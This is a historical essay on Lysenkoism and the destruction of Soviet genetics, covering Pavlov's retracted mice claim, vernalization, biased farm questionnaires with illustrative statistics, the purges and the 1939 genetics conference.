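# Lysenkoism and the destruction of Soviet genetics: how science fails when every researcher answers to one authority

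## Soviet genetics and its paymaster before 1929

Lysenkoism was a doctrine about heredity, together with the political campaign that imposed it on Soviet biology between the early 1930s and 1964. Its leader, Trofim Lysenko, was an agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family who denied that genes exist and promised the government rapid gains in harvests. He named the doctrine Michurinist biology, after the fruit breeder Ivan Michurin, and Joseph Stalin supported it. Many of its opponents lost their posts, and some lost their lives, including Nikolai Vavilov, the country's foremost plant geneticist, who died in prison in 1943. From 31 July to 7 August 1948 the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences (VASKhNIL, or the Agricultural Academy) met in Moscow and, with Stalin's approval, condemned genetics. The state then banned research and teaching in the field. Genetics returned to the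 curriculum only after Nikita Khrushchev, who had also backed Lysenko, fell from power in 1964. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) reports that most Soviet geneticists and agronomists opposed Lysenko, so many scientists could see the doctrine's errors. Some of them had been among the best in the world in their fields in the 1920s.

### Genes and the rival theory

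Mendelian genetics is the theory that traits pass from parents to offspring through discrete units, called genes, which combine in predictable ratios. Gregor Mendel worked out the ratios using garden peas in the 1860s. A pea plant carries two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and passes one of them at random to each of its offspring. If version A of a gene makes peas yellow, version a makes them green, and a single A is enough for yellow, then A is called "dominant" and a is called "recessive".

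When two hybrids are crossed (Aa × Aa), each parent is equally likely to pass on A or a, so each of the four combinations AA, Aa, aA and aa has probability ½ × ½ = ¼. Three of the four contain an A and give yellow peas, and the fourth gives green ones, so the average ratio is 3:1. A batch of 40 peas can easily contain 27 or 33 yellow ones instead of the expected 30. The green peas also show that the recessive gene passed through the hybrid generation intact, even though every hybrid was yellow.

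From 1909 the American Thomas Hunt Morgan and his team looked for mutations (changes in genes) in the fruit fly *Drosophila*. They found that one mutation, white eyes, was always inherited with the chromosome that determines sex, which *100 years of the theory of the gene* counts as further evidence that genes sit on chromosomes. The German biologist August Weismann had already argued that an animal's germ cells, which make eggs and sperm, form a line separate from the cells of its body. On that view, changes to the body cannot be inherited, so a breeder cannot train a plant into a new variety and has to find or produce the right hereditary variation, then select for it over several generations.

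The rival theory was the inheritance of acquired characteristics, or Lamarckism, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste de Lamarck. In Lamarck's own example, a giraffe stretches its neck by reaching for high branches, and its young are born with longer necks. Biologists still took the idea seriously in 1920. According to the review *Population epigenetics*, natural selection had lost ground to Lamarckian and other ideas late in the nineteenth century and had not fully recovered it in the early twentieth. Sheehan (1978) recounts in *Lysenko and Lysenkoism* that many Soviet biologists at first accepted both theories, because genes seemed to explain the heredity of individuals and Lamarckism seemed to explain how species change.

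The most striking evidence for Lamarckism came from Ivan Pavlov, the Nobel laureate known for his work on conditioned reflexes in dogs. In lectures in Britain and the United States in 1923, Pavlov described mice that had learned to run to their food at the sound of a bell. The first generation needed 300 lessons, the second 100, the third 30, the fourth 10 and the fifth 5, according to figures quoted in Hughes (2013), *Pavlov's Obscure, Retracted, and Lasting Endorsement of Lamarckian Inheritance*. Pavlov expected a later generation to run to the bell without any lessons. Time's report *The Dinner Bell*, published the same year, added the mice to a growing "pile of evidence" for the theory.

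The Moscow biologist Nikolai Kol'tsov had warned Pavlov against announcing the result. *I. P. Pavlov and Higher Nervous Activity Genetics in Pavlov Institute of Physiology* (Lopatina, Medvedeva and colleagues, 2021) describes what happened next. A second assistant, E. A. Ganike, repeated the work with new mechanical apparatus, and the mice learned in five to seven lessons. Kol'tsov asked whether Ganike had tried mice with untrained ancestors. He had, using mice from another city to be safe, and they also learned in five to seven lessons. The ancestors' training therefore made no difference, and the fall from 300 lessons must have come from something in the procedure. Any steady improvement in how the experimenter trained the animals would have produced the same series of numbers.

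Pavlov withdrew the claim in a letter to *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, on 13 May 1927, four years after making it. The retraction did him no harm. The government later paid for a large station to study the inheritance of temperament in dogs, and he put a bust of Mendel in front of it.

By then Lamarckism was losing support. In 1927 Hermann Muller, a former student of Morgan's, announced that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies. This meant that the environment could alter heredity, as Lamarckists had long held, but the mutations went in all directions and did not adapt the flies to their surroundings. The Moscow geneticist Aleksandr Serebrovsky celebrated the finding in *Pravda* as a decisive blow to Lamarckism.

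Both camps also defended their theories in Marxist terms. Lamarckists argued that their theory freed workers from the past. Geneticists replied that stable genes explained how human abilities had survived generations of poverty. Sheehan notes that the geneticists pressed for a formal repudiation of Lamarckism at a conference of Marxist scientific institutions in April 1929 and failed to get it. They were right about the biology, but they too were asking a political body to settle a scientific question.

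### The work of the 1920s

Vavilov travelled to about 50 countries to collect seeds of cultivated plants and their wild relatives, which breeders could cross to produce hardier or more productive crops. He built a network of breeding stations across the Soviet Union and a state system for testing new varieties. Yuri Filipchenko founded the country's first university department of genetics in Petrograd (later Leningrad) in 1919. Kol'tsov ran the Institute of Experimental Biology in Moscow, and in 1921 he invited the butterfly specialist Sergei Chetverikov to join it.

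Chetverikov's group got its start in August 1922, when Muller visited the institute and brought cultures of the mutant flies on which Morgan's school had built its results. The group spent two years learning the methods, partly in private seminars at members' flats, where they reported on the latest Western journals. It then used the flies to pursue its own question of whether genetics had anything to do with evolution in nature, since laboratory flies constantly produced mutations while wild flies all looked alike. The biographical entry *Chetverikov, Sergei Sergeevich* describes this question in detail.

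In a 1926 paper, Chetverikov answered that a wild species soaks up recessive mutations like a sponge. They stay invisible because nearly every carrier is Aa, but inbreeding should expose them. If a wild female is Aa and mates with an AA male, half of her young are Aa. If those brothers and sisters then mate at random, both partners are carriers in a quarter of the pairs, and a quarter of those pairs' young are aa, as in the peas. One grandchild in sixteen should therefore show the hidden trait.

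Two of Chetverikov's students caught more than 300 fertilized female flies in a remote part of the Caucasus, far from any laboratory whose escaped flies could have contaminated the sample. They bred 239 inbred lines from these females and found 32 distinct mutations, one of which appeared in about half the lines. Historians now rank Chetverikov with R. A. Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright as a founder of population genetics.

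Geneticists moved in both directions between the Soviet Union and the West. Kol'tsov sent Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky, one of Chetverikov's group, to Berlin in 1925. Theodosius Dobzhansky left Filipchenko's department for Morgan's laboratory in 1927 on a Rockefeller scholarship, as Inge-Vechtomov, Zhouravleva and Golubkova (2019) report in *The 100th Anniversary of the Department of Genetics and Biotechnology*.

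The American geneticist Leslie Dunn toured the Moscow laboratories in 1927, also with Rockefeller money, and wrote a long letter about them that Cain and Layland (2003) published in *The Situation in Genetics*. Dunn thought Chetverikov and six co-workers were the largest *Drosophila* group in Europe. The institute had almost no foreign books, and much of its equipment was homemade. Serebrovsky lived in one room with his wife and three children. Even so, Dunn found that the scientists were "working in harmony" with the new order and that the government gave research a very high priority. Cain and Layland caution that Dunn was deeply sympathetic to the Soviet experiment and saw little outside Moscow. However, the British geneticist William Bateson had visited in 1925 and formed a similar view of the government's sincerity, adding that it seemed to regard science as "the best of all propaganda".

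### Who paid

The state funded almost all of this work, and scientists had helped to design the arrangement. Before the First World War, Russian industry offered researchers almost no careers, and most of them taught for a living. The war cut off German goods and journals, and leading academics responded by planning a network of state research institutes, separate from the universities and directed at national needs. *The Great War, the Russian Civil War, and the Invention of Big Science* (Kojevnikov, 2002) shows that the Bolsheviks largely took over these plans after 1917. In 1918 the Academy of Sciences agreed to work on problems of "state-building" in return for material support and respect for its self-government. By the end of the Civil War the country had between 40 and 70 new research institutes.

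Private money disappeared over the same years. Philanthropic societies had begun to fund Russian science shortly before the revolution, but they ended with the abolition of private capital, and the state nationalized the few institutes they had created (Graham 1975, *The Formation of Soviet Research Institutes*). Few scientists seem to have seen a danger in this. The physicist Abram Ioffe, for example, returned from the United States in 1926 complaining that private donors there could distort research by funding only their favourite projects.

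A researcher's paymaster, or principal, is the person or body they work for, which can appoint, reward, silence or remove them. In the 1920s the Soviet state did not yet behave as a single principal. Its commissariats (ministries) competed to build their own research empires, and a scientist who fell out with one could turn to another. Mikhail Novikov, a biologist and rector of Moscow University, organized professors' strikes against the education commissariat while heading a commission of experts for the industrial one.

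This protection was limited because the rival commissariats all belonged to one government, whose leaders could overrule any of them. In 1922 the government exiled Novikov and some 160 other academic opponents.

Researchers make mistakes under any principal. An error can come to light in five ways, and Soviet biology in the 1920s has an example of each of these means of correction:

1. Tests against nature. Ganike's mice from untrained stock refuted Pavlov's claim.
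2. Open criticism. The biologist B. M. Zavadovsky told fellow Marxists to give up the inheritance of acquired characteristics, even if Marx and Engels had believed in it.
3. Posts and funds not controlled by one body. When Kol'tsov's institute lost its private endowment, Kol'tsov obtained support from both the agriculture and the health commissariats.
4. Contact with outside science. The Communist Academy, the party's own research centre, had offered a laboratory to the Viennese Lamarckist Paul Kammerer, but articles in the British journal *Nature* in August 1926 pointed to fraud in Kammerer's results before he could take up the post.
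5. Truthful reports to those in power. In November 1929 four leading plant scientists advised in the national farm newspaper that vernalization, a seed-chilling technique that Lysenko was promoting, needed comprehensive tests before wide use.

The authorities ignored the advice of November 1929.

### The break of 1929

In January 1929 more than 2,000 people attended a national congress of geneticists and breeders in Leningrad. The country's leaders sent welcoming telegrams, and newspapers promised that Soviet science would help farming. That month a student newspaper printed an open letter against Filipchenko. In the spring the secret police detained Chetverikov for several months and then exiled him from Moscow without charge or trial.

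Nobody has established why Chetverikov was arrested. He suspected an enemy who in 1926 had forged his signature on a postcard congratulating the Communist Academy on Kammerer's suicide. Kol'tsov, in a letter asking the writer Maxim Gorky for help, blamed a quarrel among graduate students who had drawn up ten charges against Chetverikov. Kol'tsov's two commissariats could not protect Chetverikov from the police. The arrest may have had little to do with genetics itself, but within a year the group had scattered, and nobody ever published the full results on the Caucasus flies.

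Scientists were also losing their patrons in government. In the 1920s each field had depended on a few spokesmen with personal ties to commissars, as the historian Nikolai Krementsov describes in *Stalinist Science*. Spinuzzi (2017) writes in a summary of the book, *Reading :: Stalinist Science*, that officials more or less equated Vavilov with plant science. In 1929 and 1930 nearly every commissariat changed leadership, and the spokesmen had to look for new patrons while the party centralised power.

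Stalin was meanwhile forcing the country into rapid industrialization and the peasants into collective farms. Collectivization and the seizure of grain threw agriculture into crisis and brought hunger, and Borinskaya and colleagues link this directly to the state's new demand for quick results from biologists. Vavilov saw this mainly as an opportunity. On 2 February 1930 he wrote to Dobzhansky that conditions for research kept improving and that the demand for science was "incredible". But the geneticists could promise a new crop variety no sooner than in four or five years.

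## Vernalization and the first unchecked claims, 1928 to 1935

Lysenko became known for vernalization, a way of chilling moistened seed so that winter cereals sown in spring will still flower. The effect is real, and Vavilov praised Lysenko's work on it. But Lysenko and his patrons also claimed, on very poor evidence, that chilled seed would greatly raise yields on ordinary farms, and Lysenko came to believe, wrongly, that the chilling changed the plant's heredity. In the early 1930s, when he was already known for vernalization, he offered to breed new crop varieties in two or three years, about half the time that the geneticists asked for.

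### From Azerbaijan to Odessa

Lysenko studied by correspondence at the Kiev Agricultural Institute and in 1925 took a junior post at an experimental station in Azerbaijan. *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1* (deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, 2017) describes his task as introducing legumes that farmers could sow in winter and feed to their animals in early spring, when no local fodder was growing. Cotton took all the irrigation water in summer, so a winter crop would also use water that nobody else needed.

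Lysenko's peas survived the mild winter of 1925–26, and *Pravda* credited him with "turning the barren fields of the Transcaucasus green in winter" (quoted in TheCollector's *Trofim Lysenko*). He now had a national reputation, although one crop in a mild winter could not show that peas would survive a hard one.

The peas also gave Lysenko a proper scientific problem. A variety called Victoria, which did not normally ripen early, ripened before all the others when he sowed it ahead of the winter. According to the Russian geneticist Lev Zhivotovsky in *The Unknown Lysenko* (2014), Lysenko worked out that Victoria needed more days of cold than the early varieties but went through the rest of its development faster. When it was sown in spring, its longer need for cold delayed it. After a winter in the ground, every variety had had enough cold, so Victoria ripened first.

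Lysenko went on to study the effect of temperature on cotton, wheat, rye, oats and barley, and published the results in 1928. The head of the station, Nikolai Derevitskii, was a prominent specialist in agricultural statistics. Borinskaya and colleagues note that Derevitskii encouraged Lysenko to use a method designed by one of Vavilov's colleagues. In the autumn of 1929 Lysenko moved to Odessa, where the new Ukrainian Institute of Genetics and Breeding had created a laboratory for his work on vernalization.

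### What cold does to wheat

Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn and harvest it the following summer. If they sow it in spring, it usually keeps producing leaves and forms no ears that year, because it cannot flower properly until it has been through a long cold spell. This requirement protects the plant, because wheat sown in September could otherwise begin to flower before winter, and frost would destroy the flowers.

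Vernalization supplies the cold artificially. The grower soaks the seed until it starts to sprout, then keeps it cool for several weeks. According to *The role of seasonal flowering responses in adaptation of grasses*, temperatures between 0 and 10°C normally work, and longer chilling brings earlier flowering until more cold makes no difference. The seed responds even in total darkness, and the effect persists once the plant is warm again. In one experiment, wheat plants that had spent 30 days at 5°C flowered with only eight leaves. Wheat already has four or five leaves forming when it germinates, so these plants had switched to flowering very early. Milec, Strejčková and Šafář (2023), in *Contemplation on wheat vernalization*, identify the gene *VRN1* as a key part of the mechanism. It is active in the leaves and the growing tip, where it promotes flowering.

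John Klippart in the United States and Efim Grachev in Russia had studied the chilling of seed in the nineteenth century, before Lysenko did. In 1918 the German botanist Gustav Gassner concluded that winter cereals need cold early in life to form ears. None of the three had found that chilling raised yields.

How much Lysenko added is disputed. Zhivotovsky, whose book defends Lysenko, argues that Gassner thought the cold had to act on seedlings or young plants, and that Lysenko showed it had to act on the seed as it sprouted. But Zhivotovsky also quotes the plant scientist R. O. Whyte, who wrote in 1948 that Gassner was one of the first to expose seeds to low temperatures. Whyte credited Lysenko's group with reviving interest in the subject, which seems about right. Lysenko also made a useful distinction between growth, in which a plant gains mass, and development, in which it passes through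 stages that each require their own conditions.

This part of the work attracted Vavilov because many of the plants from his expeditions flowered at different times and could not pollinate one another. With vernalization, a breeder could bring two such plants into flower together and cross them. In 1932 Vavilov told the international genetics congress at Ithaca, New York, that Lysenko had made a remarkable discovery which opened enormous possibilities for plant breeders and geneticists. He was right about the possibilities, and breeders still chill germinating seed. *Speed breeding* describes a recent protocol that cuts the cold period for winter cereals from as many as 70 days to 28, although in one trial 6 of 51 genotypes had not flowered 150 days after sowing.

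A breeder needs only a few plants to flower on a particular date and can tend them closely, whereas a collective farm needs more grain per hectare. Farmers in temperate climates prefer winter varieties because they yield more, and *Targets and mechanisms of epigenetic regulation in the temperate cereal vernalisation process* attributes the higher yield to the long period of leafy growth before flowering. Winter wheat chilled in a shed and sown in spring misses most of that period. Chilling enables the wheat to flower, but there was never much reason to expect it to yield as much as a crop sown in autumn.

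### How a laboratory method became a farm campaign

Popular histories often begin with Lysenko's father, who kept some winter wheat in a cold, damp place, sowed it in spring and got a harvest. The journalist Boris Burda, in *Revelations in Science*, wonders whether the father was hiding the grain from the authorities. The harvest came from a single field with nothing to compare it with, so it could show only that wheat treated this way forms ears.

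Officials saw vernalization as a possible answer to the grain shortage, because winter frosts regularly killed autumn sowings and the method let farmers sow the same varieties safely in spring. Aleksandr Shlikhter, the Ukrainian commissar for agriculture, began to promote it as a miracle technique. Lukas Joos, in a chapter of deJong-Lambert and Krementsov's volume, argues that press coverage of Lysenko repeated the views of Shlikhter's officials, who had their own motives for favouring him. Earlier historians had given the newspapers much of the credit for Lysenko's rise.

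The four plant scientists who asked for comprehensive tests of Lysenko's technique in November 1929 all called it promising. They were the breeders Petr Lisitsyn and Nikolai Tulaikov, the geneticist Andrei Sapegin and the plant physiologist Nikolai Maksimov. In 1931 the authorities ordered farms to start using the technique at once.

Scientists had resisted this kind of pressure before. Some years earlier, Nikolai and Boris Demchinsky had promoted another new way of growing cereals as a cure for Russia's food shortages, but it failed. Olga Elina compares the two cases in the same volume to show how much the scientific community did to promote Lysenko. Roll-Hansen, in *Der Aufstieg des Lyssenkoismus*, also stresses that genuine scientists cooperated with Lysenko voluntarily, though historians disagree about how much these scientists were to blame.

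Roll-Hansen connects this cooperation with the "practice criterion", a principle in Soviet debates about science that the truth of a theory depended on its success in practice. The principle has some merit, since a farming method that fails on farms is useless, but it requires someone to measure success, and in this case Lysenko did much of the measuring.

### The questionnaires

Lysenko's evidence on yields came largely from questionnaires that collective farms filled in. A farm sowed some chilled seed and some ordinary seed and recorded both yields. Nobody made sure that the two fields were alike or that farms with bad results sent in their forms.

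Suppose that chilling seed has no effect on yield, and that a hundred farms each have two wheat fields of equal size. One field is on better land and yields 900 kg per hectare, and the other yields 700. Each farm sows chilled seed on one field and ordinary seed on the other. A farm that sows the chilled seed on the better land records a gain of 200 kg per hectare, and a farm that sows it on the poorer land records a loss of 200 kg per hectare.

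If every farm tosses a coin to choose the field for the chilled seed, the gains and losses cancel out. But preparing the seed has taken weeks of work, and the chairman may well want to give it a good start. Suppose 60 farms sow it on their better field. Suppose also that half of the farms with a loss never return the form, because they ploughed up the failed crop or assumed they had spoiled the seed themselves.

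| Assumption | Farms reporting a gain | Farms reporting a loss | Average "effect" per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss, every farm reports | 50 | 50 | 0 kg |
| 60 farms favour the chilled seed, every farm reports | 60 | 40 | (60 × 200 − 40 × 200) ÷ 100 = +40 kg |
| The same, but half of the losses go unreported | 60 | 20 | (60 × 200 − 20 × 200) ÷ 80 = +100 kg |

On the 80 farms that report, the untreated fields average 750 kg, so a useless treatment appears to raise the yield by 13% even though nobody has lied. Collecting forms from 10,000 farms would not help, because the extra forms would have the same bias and the result would only look more certain.

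Methods for testing such claims already existed. In Britain in the 1920s, R. A. Fisher had worked out how to run field experiments so that chance decides which plots get the treatment, the results include every plot, and the experimenter can calculate how large a difference might arise by luck. Lysenko rejected this approach. Borinskaya and colleagues write that he "denied statistics". This is surprising, because his first supervisor in Azerbaijan was an expert on the subject.

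### What the trials found

By Burda's account, the breeder Petr Konstantinov systematically analysed a substantial body of yield data in 1935 and found an average gain of 4 kg per hectare, about a twentieth of what Lysenko was claiming. Lisitsyn, one of the four who had asked for tests in 1929, and the Bulgarian geneticist Doncho Kostov joined Konstantinov in criticizing the evidence from Odessa. The 4 kg figure deserves some caution because Burda does not say how many fields or seasons it covers.

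Even so, the two figures are far apart. Soviet wheat fields typically yielded 700 to 800 kg per hectare in the 1940s. On a yield of 750 kg, Konstantinov's figure is an increase of about 0.5%, too small for a farmer to notice, while Lysenko's 80 kg would be an increase of nearly 11%.

An effect as large as the one Lysenko claimed is easy to test. Suppose that the difference in yield between two neighbouring plots varies by chance with a standard deviation of 100 kg per hectare. The average difference over *n* pairs of plots then has a standard error, or typical chance error, of 100/√*n*. The usual rule of thumb is to treat a gain as real only if it is at least twice the standard error. A gain of 80 kg therefore requires a standard error of at most 40 kg, which takes only seven pairs of plots, whereas a gain of 4 kg would take 2,500 pairs.

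A sensible trial would have used more than seven pairs and covered several districts and seasons, since weather and soil vary. But Vavilov's breeding stations and the state system for testing varieties already existed, and they could have checked an effect of 80 kg within a year or two of the November 1929 advice, at almost no cost compared with a national campaign.

Preparing the seed also took a great deal of labour, and damp grain was more liable to covered smut, a fungal disease. According to Burda, farms had to sow twice as much seed to make up for damaged grains. A farm that normally sowed 150 kg per hectare would have needed another 150 kg per hectare, which was more than even the gain Lysenko claimed.

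Zhivotovsky defends vernalization by blaming the conditions on the farms. He writes that experienced specialists did well with it on small plots, but that the treatment was hard to get right elsewhere. Spring wheat needed one to two weeks at 5 to 10°C, winter wheat needed four to seven weeks at lower temperatures, and the right combination varied with the variety and the district. If the shed was slightly too warm or the grain slightly too wet, the seed could overheat or grow long sprouts that snapped off in the sowing machine. Each area would have needed its own preliminary experiments to find the right settings, and the country did not have enough trained people to run them. This is plausible, but it supports the specialists of 1929, who had wanted experiments before wide use. A method that works only in expert hands was a poor choice for hundreds of thousands of collective farms during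 an agricultural crisis. Zhivotovsky also says that vernalization often raised yields, but he gives no yield data from the small plots.

### From chilled seed to a theory of heredity

Lysenko also claimed, wrongly, that vernalization changed a plant's heredity, so that a winter variety could become a spring one. *Vernalization treatment induces site-specific DNA hypermethylation at the VERNALIZATION-A1 (VRN-A1) locus* explains that the effect of the cold passes from cell to cell as the plant grows but disappears in the next sexual generation. The offspring of a chilled winter wheat plant therefore need their own cold spell.

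An honest experimenter could still have believed in the conversion. A sack of 1,000 winter wheat seeds might contain 10 stray seeds of a spring variety. If someone sows the whole sack in spring without chilling it, only those 10 will form grain, so the next sowing will be entirely spring wheat. The conditions have selected plants that were already different, but the variety seems to have changed. Zhivotovsky himself writes that Lysenko turned spring crops into winter ones by repeated selection, a procedure that fits Mendelian genetics.

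To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would start from a single self-fertilized plant that breeds true, chill half of its seeds, and then grow the offspring of both groups without cold. Pavlov had withdrawn his claim about mice after Kol'tsov asked for much the same comparison, but Lysenko built a general theory of heredity on his own claim.

Lysenko had help from Isaak Prezent, a philosopher who worked on Marxist interpretations of Darwin and led a society of Marxist biologists. Borinskaya and colleagues date their partnership to February 1932, while deJong-Lambert and Krementsov date it to 1934. Until then Lysenko's ideas had mostly concerned the effect of temperature on plant development. Prezent helped him extend them to heredity and evolution, and together they argued that there were no genes and that a breeder could "retrain" plants by changing the conditions in which they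 grew. The doctrine was named after Michurin, who died in 1935, but it had little to do with his own ideas.

The theory also made Lysenko's timetable look possible. Wheat normally fertilizes itself. A hybrid between two varieties carries two different versions, Aa, of every gene in which its parents differ, and half of the offspring of an Aa plant are Aa again. The share of these genes that are still mixed therefore halves with every generation, from 100% in the hybrid to 50%, 25% and 12.5%. A breeder who makes the cross in the first year and grows one generation a year reaches 12.5% only in the fifth. In the third year half of these genes are still mixed, and a farmer who sowed the seed would get an uneven crop. Growing extra generations in a greenhouse, which vernalization helps with, can save years, but it doesn't reduce the number of generations needed.

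By this arithmetic, the geneticists' promise of four to five years was already ambitious. But if a plant's conditions determined its heredity, the arithmetic did not apply, and two to three years sounded reasonable. Lysenko soon reported success, which Borinskaya and colleagues describe as imaginary. To officials under pressure to produce grain, the difference between the two schools was that the geneticists would take two years longer.

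### Patrons and enemies

Lysenko's standing with the government rose quickly. In 1932 he acquired his own journal, the *Bulletin of Vernalization*, so he no longer had to convince editors at other journals. After the famine of 1932–33, Iakov Iakovlev, the Soviet commissar for agriculture, asked Vavilov to give Lysenko full assistance. Borinskaya and colleagues believe Vavilov did so in good faith. He had praised the work before the request, so he need not have been acting out of fear, but by then it would have been hard to tell his scientific opinion from his duty as president of the Agricultural Academy. In 1934 Lysenko joined the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences and became scientific head of the Odessa institute.

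By 1935 it was plain on the farms that vernalization took far too much labour and could do harm by reducing the share of seeds that germinated. Lysenko blamed enemies. This explanation appealed to Stalin, who was already using terror against supposed enemies across the country. It also protected vernalization from bad results, because Lysenko could attribute them to sabotage while still counting good harvests in its favour.

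It must also have affected what farms were willing to report. A chairman who admitted that the chilled seed had failed could now be suspected of having wrecked it. In the example above, half of the farms with a loss kept quiet, and the apparent gain was 100 kg per hectare. If the other half also keep quiet out of fear, only the 60 successes are reported and the apparent gain doubles to 200 kg, although the treatment still does nothing.

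Critics could still collect and publish figures in 1935, but the press went on praising vernalization. That year Vavilov lost the presidency of the Agricultural Academy, and Lysenko became a member of both the academy and the Central Executive Committee, formally the highest body of the state. Farms sowed 2.1 million hectares with vernalized seed in 1935, according to Burda's figures. By 1940 the area had grown to 14 million hectares, more than an eighth of the country's cultivated land.

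## Public debate, terror and a test of Mendel's law, 1936 to 1941

In December 1936 the Agricultural Academy held a session in Moscow on the dispute over genetics. In a speech called "Two Trends in Genetics", Lysenko set his own agrobiology against Mendelian genetics and argued that Soviet biology could not contain both. Until then biologists had held a range of views about him. Vavilov, for example, had praised his work on chilled seed while still believing in genes, a position that became much harder to hold after the speech.

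Lysenko and the geneticists disagreed about how to improve wheat. Because wheat fertilizes itself, the plants of an old variety have almost the same genes. The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen had called the descendants of one such plant a "pure line" and found that selection within it achieves nothing, because its plants differ only through soil, weather and other conditions. Lysenko held that long self-fertilization harms a variety and that crossing plants within it improves the seed. Geneticists saw no reason for this to work, since crossing two plants with the same genes produces another plant with those genes. Serebrovsky told the session that Lysenko's campaign was "an attempt to throw us backward a half-century".

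A few seasons of field trials could have settled the question about wheat. But Lysenko's supporters also accused the geneticists of blindly following bourgeois science, a charge no field trial could answer. The fish geneticist V. S. Kirpichnikov recalls this accusation in a memoir, *N. I. Vavilov, N. K. Kol'tsov and the Struggle for Genetics*.

Muller, who had moved to the Soviet Union in 1933 at Vavilov's invitation, made things worse in 1936 by writing to Stalin. He enclosed his book *Out of the Night*, which recommended eugenics, or improving the human race by selective breeding. Stalin had it translated and was appalled. *Human genetics in troubled times and places* treats this as the start of the destruction of Russian genetics, which seems too strong, because Vavilov had already lost the presidency of the Agricultural Academy in 1935. But the letter reminded Stalin of the link between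 genetics and eugenics three years after the Nazis came to power. In 1937 the authorities closed the Moscow Institute of Medical Genetics, and in 1938 they shot its former director, Solomon Levit.

The government had also agreed to host the next International Congress of Genetics in Moscow in 1937, but it changed its mind. The congress met in Edinburgh in 1939 and elected Vavilov its president, but the authorities did not let him or the other Soviet delegates attend. By then Muller had left the Soviet Union.

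### Who died, and why

The December session took place as the Great Purge was intensifying. The state shot hundreds of thousands of people in 1937 and 1938, most of whom had nothing to do with biology. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, the state shot 12 of the Agricultural Academy's 52 members on false charges between 1936 and 1938.

The dead included the academy's president, A. I. Muralov, and his deputies, A. S. Bondarenko and G. K. Meister. In April 1937 Lysenko had complained at a presidium meeting that the academy's leaders gave him too little support. All three were dead soon afterwards, and Lysenko became president in 1938.

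The order of events suggests that the complaint led to their deaths, but does not prove it. The purge fell heavily on senior officials in every field, so the heads of a large state academy were in danger whatever their views on genetics. The figure of 12 therefore counts the academy's losses to the terror as a whole, and only an unknown part of them resulted from the genetics dispute. It also excludes geneticists who were not members. Borinskaya and colleagues write that many geneticists and agronomists were shot but that exact numbers are unavailable.

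The connection with genetics is much clearer in Kol'tsov's case. In January 1939 the academicians Bakh and Keller and several others attacked Kol'tsov and the biologist Lev Berg in *Pravda*, under a headline saying that the Academy of Sciences had no place for pseudo-scientists. In April the Academy removed Kol'tsov from the institute he had founded in 1917, citing his "pseudoscientific theories" and his "idealistic distortion" of the study of heredity. His opponents also dug up his old articles on eugenics and said they helped fascism.

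Kirpichnikov, who worked at the institute for almost nine years, remembers that Kol'tsov went through the new Russian and foreign journals every evening and pencilled on each cover which member of staff should read which page. Kol'tsov let people choose their own subjects, and he helped Kirpichnikov publish theoretical articles that he disagreed with. Kol'tsov died of a blood clot in the heart in 1940, and his wife and fellow researcher, Mariya Sadovnikova-Kol'tsova, killed herself the next day. Kirpichnikov blames the persecution for Kol'tsov's death, but a count of people shot or imprisoned would include neither Kol'tsov nor his wife.

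In June 1939 Prezent and Lysenko sent a complaint about Vavilov to Viacheslav Molotov, the head of the government. They wrote that his public statements were anti-Soviet and that he and other geneticists were trying to give the impression that science was "being persecuted in our country". If Vavilov now protested about the pressure on geneticists, his protest would be evidence for the charge.

### The conference of October 1939

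Four months later Vavilov and Lysenko debated in public. The editors of *Under the Banner of Marxism*, the leading Soviet philosophical journal, called a conference on genetics in Moscow from 7 to 14 October 1939, and 53 people spoke. Three of the speeches appeared in English as *Genetics in the Soviet Union* (Vavilov, Lysenko and Polyakov, 1940).

Vavilov began with results from abroad. American breeders had produced inbred lines of maize and crossed them, and farmers sowed the hybrids on 15 million acres in 1938. According to the US Department of Agriculture, the hybrids raised the harvest by two and a half million tons. That is about 400 kg per hectare, or five times the gain Lysenko had claimed for vernalized wheat. Canadian breeders had stopped an epidemic of stem rust by crossing wheats to produce resistant varieties.

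Vavilov then defended the distinction between what a plant inherits (its genotype) and what it looks like after growing in particular conditions (its phenotype). He said that Lysenko's school denied this distinction and that the Commissariat of Agriculture was already changing the methods of every breeding station to suit Lysenko, with no experimental data to justify it. He reported that staff at the Polar Station had stopped crossing wheat and barley and were grafting plants instead. When Vavilov attributed this to Lysenko's influence, Lysenko replied, "My influence has lasted only a year; yours has lasted more than twenty."

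Grafting mattered because Lysenko believed it could produce "vegetative hybrids". A gardener can join the top of one plant to the roots of another, and Lysenko claimed that the two exchange hereditary traits through their sap. If so, genes on chromosomes could not be the whole basis of heredity, because chromosomes do not travel from the roots to the top. He brought exhibits from a colleague who had grafted "Humbert", a tomato with long fruit, on to "Ficarazzi", which has round, ribbed fruit. Some plants grown from the seed of the grafted "Humbert" bore round fruit.

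Stray pollen or impure seed would produce the same result. Lysenko did not say how many plants his colleagues had grown or whether they had protected the flowers from other pollen. In another experiment, a worker named Alexeeva sowed seed of the ungrafted strains for comparison, but Lysenko did not say how those plants turned out. He said he had chosen his exhibit from her experiment because it was the most interesting. Vavilov had already told the conference that twentieth-century work on grafts, including plants whose tissues had grown together, showed that the cells of each kind kept their own heredity.

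Lysenko also made some fair points. He quoted Vavilov's statements from a few years earlier that Western breeders paid little attention to genetics and worked by intuition, whereas Vavilov was now telling the conference that genetic theory guided them throughout. Lysenko asked which variety Soviet stations had produced in 10 to 20 years of inbreeding, and complained that nobody had compared the expensive "elite" seed from breeding stations with ordinary seed of the same variety. That comparison was worth making, but Lysenko had been president of the Agricultural Academy since 1938 and could have arranged it himself.

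Lysenko's account of his own position shows that the government wanted biologists to produce new crop varieties on a deadline. On 6 January 1939 it had told the academy and the commissariat to produce a cold-resistant winter rye for Siberia within two to three years and a winter wheat within three to five. Lysenko said he would be held responsible for any failure and would welcome even a hint from the Mendelians about how to meet the deadline. The Mendelians had no method that could guarantee a new variety so quickly. A scientist who called the deadline unrealistic was of no use to Lysenko, who could not tell the government the same thing without giving up the promise his career depended on.

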